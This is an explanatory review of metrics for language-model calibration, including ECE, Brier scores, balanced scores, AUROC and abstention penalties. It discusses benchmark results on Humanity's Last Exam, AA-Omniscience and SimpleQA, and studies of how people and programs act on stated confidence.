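Reweighting compares A and B at 60% accuracy by multiplying each of A's right answers by 0.75 and each of its wrong answers by 2. Out of 100 answers, the 80 right ones then count as 60 and the 20 wrong ones count as 40. A's confidence is still 0.8, so its ECE rises to 0.20, which is higher than B's. This meets the paper's definition of a ranking reversal, even though A's confidence matched its actual accuracy of 80%.

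Which model has the lower ECE also depends on the accuracy chosen for the comparison. If B is reweighted up to 80% accuracy instead, A has the lower ECE, at zero compared with 0.05 for B.

Varied confidences don't solve the problem. Reweighting multiplies the odds of being right at every confidence level by the same factor,

k = [b/(1 − b)] / [a/(1 − a)].

Reweighting from 80% to 60% accuracy gives k = 0.375. Answers that a calibrated model gave a confidence of 0.9 then appear to be right 77% of the time, and those it gave 0.5 appear to be right 27% of the time. Reweighting to a lower accuracy therefore makes any calibrated model whose confidences lie strictly between 0 and 1 look overconfident at every level, while the less accurate model keeps its original score.

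This handicap can be large. On TriviaQA, a perfectly calibrated model with the larger Qwen's accuracy and a constant confidence of 0.717 would have had an ECE of 0.303 after reweighting, only slightly lower than the smaller Qwen's 0.328. The paper reports that reversals became much more common once the accuracy gap exceeded ten percentage points. That fits the paper's argument about confounding, but a handicap that grows with the gap would produce the same pattern.

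The paper's appendix states that the method assumes the distribution of a model's confidence on right answers would stay the same if its accuracy changed, and so would the distribution on wrong answers. Similar assumptions make sense in parts of medicine. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proposes a score that averages over different proportions of patients in each class, which is useful because a disease can be more common in one clinic than another but look the same in those who have it. But a calibrated language model has to lower its confidence on harder questions to stay calibrated, which violates the assumption.

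Matching has a related problem, because it also selects questions by their outcome. Suppose A gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, while B gives every answer 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, and A gets every question right that B gets right. Both are perfectly calibrated. Out of 100 questions, matching drops the 20 that only A got right, and accuracy on the other 80 is 75%. On those 80, A looks overconfident by 0.05 and B looks underconfident by 0.15.

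Using shared answers avoids this, since a model whose confidences are calibrated on those answers still has an ECE of zero. But it tests a different skill, because a model may judge another model's answers well and still overrate its own. Users mostly see a model's confidence in its own answers.

Reweighting is useful for checking whether a model scores better only because it has more right answers. The larger Qwen's Brier score on TriviaQA was 0.205 before reweighting and 0.387 after. These scores imply an average penalty of about 0.64 on its wrong answers. The smaller model's average penalty on wrong answers was at most 0.53, because its total score was 0.312 and 58.6% of its answers were wrong. So the larger model was more confident when it was wrong, which the raw scores don't show.

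Reweighting can't establish whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Ordinary ECE estimates that, and anyone who plans to rely on the stated confidences should compute it on the model's real mix of right and wrong answers. AUROC can be used to compare how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Reweighting doesn't change AUROC, because AUROC only compares right answers with wrong ones.

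### The Balanced Brier Score

When a model is very accurate, its few mistakes have little effect on a calibration metric averaged over all answers. In *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned small and large language models on text classification with logistic regression, an older and simpler method that is usually well calibrated. The language models classified more texts correctly but were markedly overconfident. Even so, they sometimes had better ECE and Brier scores than logistic regression.

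Suppose a language model is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.99, while logistic regression is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.85. The language model has the better ECE, 0.04 against 0.05, and a far better Brier score. But it makes five times as many errors as its confidence implies, while logistic regression makes only a third more.

Fonseca and colleagues propose the Balanced Brier Score, which balances the contributions of right and wrong answers within each confidence bin. The language models were much worse calibrated by this score than by ECE or the ordinary Brier score, and the calibration curves were consistent with this result.

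The balancing has a cost, though. If right and wrong answers get equal weight in a bin with confidence p, the bin's score is

½(1 − p)² + ½p².

The formula no longer depends on the bin's accuracy. As long as the bin contains at least one right and one wrong answer, the score is the same whether 60% or 99% of the answers are right, and it is lowest at p = 0.5. The score is therefore not proper. The table shows the effect on models that give every answer the same confidence.

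| Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Balanced Brier Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.049 | 0.490 |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.163 | 0.373 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.453 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.340 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The worst-calibrated model in the table gets the best balanced score. Of the two perfectly calibrated models, the more accurate one scores worse only because its accuracy justifies more confident predictions. A language model could therefore score worse than logistic regression on this measure even if both were perfectly calibrated. The calibration curves are better evidence that these language models were overconfident.

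Another score with nearly the same name balances the classes over the whole test instead of within bins. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) averages the Brier scores of the two outcomes, transplanted and discarded kidneys. Doing the same with right and wrong answers is equivalent to reweighting a model to 50% accuracy. This score isn't proper for the original answers either. If 80% of all answers are right, a group that is 90% right would get its best score with a confidence of 0.69. The kidney study also reports the ordinary Brier score and calibration curves, so readers can compare them with the balanced score.

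### Forecasts of the same events

The accuracy problem largely goes away when models forecast the same outside events, because the uncertainty term is then the same for all of them. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) drew 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and gave six older models only the questions. They compared each model with a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved to "yes". The table covers events that resolved on or after June 30, 2025.

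| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

The smaller Qwen model would have done better by giving the constant forecast every time. In paired comparisons, the larger Qwen beat the smaller one by 0.024. Neither newer Claude model beat its predecessor, and Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.1 by 0.009 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.017). The researchers set the date boundary by the earliest Claude training cutoff, so the newer models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. Their lack of improvement is more striking because that exposure should have helped them.

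The study also splits the Brier score of Opus (it doesn't say which version) for events before and after the cutoff.

| Part of the score | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from June 30, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

On the later events, Opus had a better Brier score and better calibration but was worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score improved by 0.014, while the uncertainty term fell by 0.018. Measured against the constant forecast, Opus actually did slightly worse on the later events, with an improvement of 0.022 instead of 0.026. The later events were easier to score well on because their outcomes were more lopsided. (The 95% intervals for reliability and for resolution overlap between the two periods, so these changes are uncertain.)

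The same caution applies to the study's finding that the type of event mattered more than the choice of model. For example, Opus 4.1 had a raw Brier score of 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports. But any sensible model will get a low raw score in a category where nearly every question resolves to "no". There were also only 34 geopolitical questions.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

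The most widely reported calibration figures for more recent models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Models give a confidence with each answer. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, ranks models by accuracy and also shows their root-mean-square calibration error as a percentage. This error is the square root of the reliability term, so it is at least as large as ECE with the same bins.

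A model that always gave 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 100 minus its accuracy. The last column below shows that figure for comparison with the calibration errors on the leaderboard in late November 2026.

| Place by accuracy | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39 | 45.2 |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20 | 53.5 |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51 | 53.6 |
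| 11 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 34.4% | 46 | 65.6 |
| 12 (GPT-5 Pro) | 31.6% | 49 | 68.4 |
| 17 (Kimi K2.5) | 24.4% | 67 | 75.6 |
| 20 | 20.3% | 34 | 79.7 |

The models in second and third place make the cleanest comparison because their accuracy is almost identical, so it can't explain why the second has a calibration error of 20 and the third 51. The third-placed model's error is only slightly lower than it would have been if the model had given 100% confidence for every answer.

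Accuracy explains much of the 12-point difference in calibration error between the first- and third-placed models. If both had always claimed 100% confidence, the first-placed model's higher accuracy would still have made its error 8 points lower.

Rankings by accuracy and by calibration error often disagree. The most accurate model has almost twice the calibration error of the second most accurate, and the model in twentieth place for accuracy has a lower calibration error than the one in first. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 45.9%, among the February 2026 results that the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists by name. Its calibration error was 50, worse than the 46 of Claude Opus 4.6, which was much less accurate.

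These errors probably overstate how overconfident the models are on ordinary questions. A question could reach human reviewers only if several leading models of the time got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Choosing questions that models get wrong makes even a calibrated model look overconfident, as matching did in the example above. The effect should be strongest for the models used in the selection and weaker for newer ones, to the extent that they make different mistakes. Mistakes in the original answer key have a similar effect, because a confident, correct answer counts as a confident error wherever the key is wrong. The wiki article reports that a 2025 investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The Center for AI Safety has since released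 a cleaned-up version as a separate set, HLE-Rolling.

### Accuracy and hallucination on AA-Omniscience

Another benchmark measures whether models hold back when they don't know, without asking for a confidence at all. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics to models that were free to decline. Their hallucination rate is

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all responses that aren't fully correct),

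where the denominator includes partly right answers and refusals. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 were both right 39% of the time, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave a wrong answer to about 49% of all the questions, and Grok 4 to about 39%. Claude 4.5 Haiku knew much less, with 16% accuracy, but its hallucination rate was only 26%.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has since removed the test questions that had become too easy, so newer scores aren't comparable with these. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a different model led on each of three measures at the start of November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

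The published figures imply that Fable 5.1, which had a net score of 46, answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. The net score gives the two equal weight, so a model maximizes it by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Fable gives about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon but also about 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

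The hallucination rate can also mislead on its own. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 20%, because 10 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly were wrong answers. A later version gets 80 right and 8 wrong, and declines 12. It makes fewer mistakes and answers far more questions correctly, but its hallucination rate doubles to 40%, because the 8 wrong answers are now divided by only 20 questions.

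OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out later that month. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy on AA-Omniscience and lists factual knowledge among OpenAI's strengths. Users can't tell from accuracy alone how often either model answers wrongly when it could have declined. Two models with the same accuracy can differ by ten wrong answers in every 100 questions, as the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 show.

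## Studies in which people or systems act on the confidence

A program can use a model's confidence to decide which answers to pass along, a model can use its own confidence to decide whether to answer, and a person can treat the model's confidence as advice. There is good evidence that better calibration improves the program's decisions, but the evidence is weak for the model's decisions and mixed for the person's.

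### Selective answering

In selective answering, a system answers when its confidence is at or above a threshold. Otherwise it abstains or passes the question to a person or another model. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

A risk–coverage curve is built from answers sorted from most to least confident. If the k most confident of n answers include e wrong ones, the curve has a point at coverage k/n and risk e/k. At full coverage, the risk is the model's error rate.

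The table shows one set of 100 answers, 76 of them right, with three different sets of confidences.

| | Calibrated | Inflated | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in 40 answers, 38 of them right | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Confidence in 40 answers, 30 of them right | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Confidence in 20 answers, 8 of them right | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.164 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.5 |
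| Risk at 40% coverage | 5% | 5% | 24% on average |
| Coverage with a threshold of 0.9 | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Risk with a threshold of 0.9 | 5% | 15% | no answers |

Suppose a company's staff have time to check 60 of the 100 answers, so the system sends out the 40 most confident without a check. Because the share sent out is fixed, only the order of the confidences matters. The inflated confidences therefore work as well as the calibrated ones. The constant confidence has an ECE of zero but is no better than choosing at random.

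Suppose the company instead sets a threshold of 0.9 before seeing any results, because it wants at most 10% of the answers it passes on to be wrong. Using the inflated confidences, it passes on 80 answers, of which 12 (15%) are wrong. Calibration therefore matters when the threshold is set in advance. Someone with labelled test answers could correct the problem by raising the threshold to 0.95, which would make the inflated confidences as good as the calibrated ones again.

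Other users set a tolerable risk and want the highest coverage within it. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models directly for this goal. Its reward depends on a threshold computed from a whole set of questions at the chosen risk, whereas rewards like RLCR's compare the confidence in each answer with whether that answer is correct.

### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

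A model can also choose when to abstain, but most tests discourage this. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy scoring gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty and one gave minimal credit.

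On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini model answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the rest. So o4-mini was more accurate, even though it made almost four times as many errors. When both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

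The remedy is to penalize errors. Give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The costs are in the same ratio as in the threshold losses that add up to a proper score.) C. K. Chow published the theory of this kind of rule in 1970. What Kalai and colleagues add is the proposal to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when guessing is free and hold back when errors are costly.

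The experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They included a simple check to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. Without a stated scoring rule, this check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. With the rule stated, the check helped at every penalty, including zero, though at zero it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

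Stating the rule also made the models abstain more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. They still answered too often. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so never answering would have scored better.

### Objections to threshold penalties

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that penalties will still be necessary as models become more accurate, because some real questions have no answer that a model could find, so accuracy can never reach 100%. Kalai and colleagues also argue that separate tests for hallucination would not be enough, because developers would still care more about the main benchmarks, most of which reward guessing.

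They concede more to the objection that real users rarely say how serious an error would be. A model might follow stated penalties perfectly and still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary request. They suggest also testing models without stating a rule and scoring errors with penalties that suit each situation, but admit that the harm from an error is hard to assess. They also accept that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

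*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also points out that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model knows its chance of being right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some questions but acts as if the figure were 90%. At a threshold of 0.75, it will answer them all and lose 0.6 points per question on average. The penalty reveals this overconfidence but can correct it only if someone also uses the penalty in training.

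A rise in abstention doesn't prove that a model is following a confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.9. Abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise, but without the line, the same increase in threshold was accompanied by a 5.5-point fall.

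On average, a model declined to answer 13.5% of the questions at one threshold and then answered them at a stricter one, which is inconsistent if its belief about the answer stayed the same. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

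### Whether models act on the confidence they state

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's decision to answer agrees with the confidence it reports. They tested ten models from 2025, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and the school mathematics set GSM8K. A right answer scored 1 point, abstaining scored 0, and a wrong answer lost a number of points stated in the prompt, up to 100. The models had to report their confidence but weren't told how high it should be before they answered, so they had to work out, for example, that a penalty of 10 calls for a confidence of at least 0.91.

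As the penalty rose, average confidence, ECE, the Brier score and the quality of the ranking hardly changed. The models almost never abstained. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Stable confidence was not necessarily well calibrated. On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. On GPQA Diamond, several models were fairly well calibrated but did not act on their stated confidence. GPT-5-nano's average confidence there was 0.675, far too low to justify answering at a penalty of 10 or more. At those penalties, its decisions agreed with its stated confidence on only 0.5% of the questions.

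The next table gives average scores at penalties of 10 or more, with scores divided by 1 plus the penalty to make them comparable across penalties. A model that always abstains scores zero. For the "threshold" columns, the researchers ignored the model's decision about whether to answer and counted an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough for the penalty.

| Model | Last Exam: ECE | Model decides | Threshold | GPQA: ECE | Model decides | Threshold |
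|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0.066 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 | 0.070 | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0.089 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 | 0.235 | −0.262 | −0.030 |

On GPQA, GPT-5-nano had a much better ECE than Qwen3-Next but a slightly worse score when each model made its own decisions. The formula predicts this, because a model that answers every question gets an adjusted score equal to its accuracy minus the threshold, regardless of its confidence. When the researchers applied the threshold themselves, GPT-5-nano scored higher.

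The gains from the threshold look large partly because the models' own decisions scored so poorly. On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models still scored below zero with the threshold, so anyone relying on their stated confidence would have scored higher by discarding every answer.

GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3 Flash also had nearly the same ECE on that exam, but their scores with the threshold were very different. GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 0.506 and Gemini's was 0.888, so many fewer of GPT-5-nano's wrong answers could pass the threshold. On GSM8K, however, GPT-5-nano understated its confidence, and the threshold lowered its score across all penalties from 0.434 to 0.425 by discarding right answers.

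The study has limits. It used only 128 questions per penalty from Humanity's Last Exam and from GSM8K, and a model's stated confidence may not reflect all the information it has about its answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that confidence does influence abstention. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 four-option questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. In the second prompt, they also warned it that some questions might have no right answer and urged caution. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence, taken from token probabilities, predicted which questions it abstained on far better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

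Researchers tested whether confidence affects abstention by altering the internal state of Google's Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with high or low confidence. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

However, a program that kept GPT-4o's most confident answers would probably have chosen much better than the model did. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it chose to answer. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on similar questions. If its confidence ranked these answers equally well, at least 81% of the most confident 43% would have been right, because any more wrong answers among them would have lowered the AUROC below 0.90.

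### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a program applies the threshold, coverage can never rise as the threshold rises, but the results may still not be useful. Moon tried this with P(True) values recalibrated by isotonic regression on labelled answers to questions from the same sets. The results below are averages over the 12 model versions.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of those answers |
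|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

When the models themselves chose whether to answer, using the "I abstain" format, they answered 7 to 9% of the questions at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program scored clearly higher than the models did, mostly because it answered more questions. At 0.75, the difference in scores was too small to distinguish from chance.

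The same experiment shows how much calibration matters when the threshold is fixed. Moon's scoring gives t points for abstaining at threshold t, so a system that never answers earns 0.75 at a threshold of 0.75. Raw P(True) earned 0.650, less than never answering, and the recalibrated version earned 0.762, slightly more. The isotonic regression used for recalibration barely changes the order of the answers, so nearly all of this improvement must come from better calibration rather than better ranking.

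Good calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. When Moon fitted the recalibration to TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes more obscure facts, the program answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and did worse than never answering. When the recalibration was fitted to PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" format at 0.5. A low ECE on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a fixed threshold will work on a company's own questions. Similar caution applies to agents that use predicted success to choose tasks.

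### How people respond to calibrated probabilities

People don't apply a fixed threshold the way a program does. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether calibrating a model changes what people do with its predictions. In one experiment, 150 people saw a neural network's rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers, rated how likely they were to approve each loan, and could revise the rating after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. The participants were American online workers, 30 for each version of the forecasts and 35 for each version of the loan predictions.

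The versions included the network's original probabilities, calibrated probabilities, and calibrated probabilities with a further correction based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat risk. According to this theory, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Under the study's formula and setting, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. To compensate, the correction pushes the displayed numbers towards 0 and 1, which deliberately makes them miscalibrated. Another version applied the correction to the original probabilities, and a control paired the corrected numbers with random outcomes.

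Calibration lowered ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. It had no clear effect on people's trust in the model or on how closely their actions followed its predictions. In both experiments, people's actions followed the predictions significantly more closely with the correction added than with calibration alone. Trust ratings still didn't differ, except that people trusted the random control less.

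The study measured the correlation between predictions and actions but didn't compare the quality of the decisions, and people who follow a model more closely don't necessarily make better ones. The rain decisions were also hypothetical, and with 30 to 35 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of calibration.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* examined what people learn from a model that they will later have to work without. Three groups of 100 novices practised judging images of blood cells with the same network, which was 94% accurate. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were underconfident. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were within 10 percentage points of 0 or 100% for more than 80% of the images. The third saw only the predicted category. Everyone was then tested without the network.

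| Network's display | Reliability term of the display | Change in people's reliability term | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | 0.036 | −0.020 | +3.8 points |
| Recalibrated | 0.005 | about zero | +3.0 points |
| Category only | – | about zero | +2.6 points |

Only the group that saw the worse-calibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Seeing cautious probabilities seems to have made novices more cautious without teaching them which cells were hard to judge. The differences in accuracy between groups were small enough to be chance, so the better-calibrated group wasn't clearly better at classifying cells. Better calibration could still help someone who acts only on high-confidence judgments. The test took place in the same session as the practice, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasts.

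In contrast, a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, described by Nizri and colleagues, found that people who had an AI's help while deciding made more accurate final decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it was. The most useful display may therefore be more extreme than the calibrated one for someone taking advice, and more cautious for someone learning. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any altered version.

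Calibration is an unreliable measure of how useful a model is to people. In the rain experiment, ECE improved more than tenfold, but people acted much as before. A developer who says that better calibration helps users should measure users' decisions with and without the change, and the consequences of their mistakes.

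## The case for each measure as the basis for a claim

A developer who claims that a model reliably judges its own answers has to choose a measure to publish as evidence. Researchers have argued for calibration error, proper scores, AUROC and counts of confident errors.

### Calibration error alone

Nixon and colleagues wanted a single number that measures only calibration, to compare recalibration methods. They didn't think a proper score could do this, because neural networks trained to minimize one were often miscalibrated. In their tests, the temperature that minimized calibration error also differed from the one that minimized log loss.

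Calibration error is easy to read, too. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by an average of five percentage points, while a Brier score of 0.21 has no such plain meaning. And if a table already lists accuracy, ECE doesn't have to reward it a second time. A calibrated model has an ECE of zero whatever its accuracy, while its Brier score also depends on how often it is right. (The separation is incomplete, because an overconfident model's ECE falls when its accuracy rises.)

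Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give a theoretical reason to care about calibration. Suppose you lose 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain. If you knew the true chance of rain, you would do best to carry the umbrella whenever it was at least 10%. Gopalan and Hu prove that if the forecasts are calibrated and you have no other information, you can't do better than to apply the same rule to the forecasts. This is because it rains on a share p of the days with a forecast of p, so each action's average loss on those days is exactly what the forecast implies. The same is true for every decision problem, and only calibrated forecasts have this property for all of them.

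*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) measures miscalibration as the payoff lost by taking forecasts at face value in the worst possible decision problem, with payoffs between 0 and 1. This loss is at least the square of ECE and at most twice ECE, so an ECE of 0.05 means a worst-case loss between 0.0025 and 0.10. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls ECE a loose bound for this reason.

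The guarantee also requires an ECE computed separately at each confidence value. The binned ECE that most papers publish can be lower, because opposite errors cancel within a bin. But without bins, tiny changes in confidence can change the ECE a lot. In an example adapted from Gopalan and Hu, a model is right half the time and always states 0.5, so its ECE is zero. If it instead states 0.501 for its right answers and 0.499 for its wrong ones, its ECE rises to 0.499, even though its confidence now separates right from wrong perfectly.

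In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) want a calibration score next to the main result of every benchmark. They found no calibration results in public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They argue that if two models are both right 90% of the time, the one whose confidence tracks its correctness is more useful because it flags its errors.

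Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model will flag its doubtful answers. A model that gets 90% of its answers right and states 0.9 for every one is perfectly calibrated but flags none of them. Gopalan and Hu accept this objection and say that calibration can't stand alone as a test of quality. In calibration's defense, the constant confidence misleads nobody. A user who needs 95% certainty will reject all the answers, a user who needs 80% will accept them all, and both are making the best use of the information they have. A low calibration error can therefore support the claim that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, but not the claim that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

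### A proper score with its parts

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, think calibration metrics should play no role in judging a finished system. In their view, probabilities are as good as the decisions people make with them, and proper scores average the losses from those decisions. When one system has a lower ECE and the other has a lower error rate, a proper score settles which is better, but publishing both measures doesn't.

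They divide the score by that of a system that ignores its input and always gives the overall frequencies, which makes the result easier to interpret. For a model's confidence in its own answers, this means dividing by the uncertainty term. A result above 1 means the model's confidences score worse than a constant confidence equal to its accuracy. The confidences that Qwen3-14B stated on EntityQuestions would score about 2.3 after this division, and those from the probe of its internal state would score about 0.5.

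They do see a use for calibration metrics during development, to show whether a system needs recalibrating. For this they propose

calibration loss = score before recalibration − score after recalibration,

and they report it as a percentage of the score before recalibration. This percentage is the share of the score that recalibration removes. They fit the correction to different data from the data they score, so an overfitted correction can make the calibration loss negative. The table gives some of their results, using log loss divided by that of the constant system. ECE here concerns only the class that the system chose.

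| Task and system | Log loss before | After | Share removed | ECE before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of image, ResNet-20 | 0.122 | 0.101 | 17.2% | 0.039 |
| Ten kinds of image, RepVGG | 0.092 | 0.074 | 19.9% | 0.032 |
| A hundred kinds of image, RepVGG | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.8% | 0.056 |
| Matching voices to speakers | 1.966 | 0.008 | 99.6% | 0.018 |

On the ten-class images, RepVGG without recalibration (0.092) beats recalibrated ResNet-20 (0.101). It also had lower costs in all three decision problems that Ferrer and Ramos tried. Someone who had to use one of the two without changing it would do better with RepVGG, even though it is miscalibrated.

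The voice system had the lowest ECE in the table, yet its log loss was almost twice what it would have been if the system had ignored the recordings, and nearly all of that loss came from miscalibration. The hundred-class system had the highest ECE, but recalibration hardly helped it, though Ferrer and Ramos admit that their correction may have been too simple for that case. The same arithmetic applies to a language model stating confidence in its own answers, although none of these systems is one.

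In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) show how easily a useless method can look like the best one. They measured a popular image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as its confidence for every other image. They call this mean replacement recalibration. The next table compares it with serious methods on 40,000 test images.

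| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Mean replacement | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

If a paper reported only accuracy and ECE, as several influential ones did, mean replacement would look like the best method. Both proper scores show that it isn't, and Chidambaram and Ge note that AUROC would too.

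The proper scores expose it partly because of how the test works. The classifier has to give a probability to all 1,000 categories, and mean replacement spreads the rest evenly among the 999 it didn't choose. About nine-tenths of its log loss comes from images whose true category received one of those tiny shares. A language model that states only a confidence in its own answer has no other categories to score, so its Brier score gets worse under mean replacement only if resolution was larger than the reliability term. Resolution was not larger for Qwen3-14B on EntityQuestions, where a constant confidence would have more than halved the Brier score while lowering AUROC to chance. The total score would have hidden that loss, but resolution would have shown it by dropping to zero, which is a good reason to publish the parts as well as the total.

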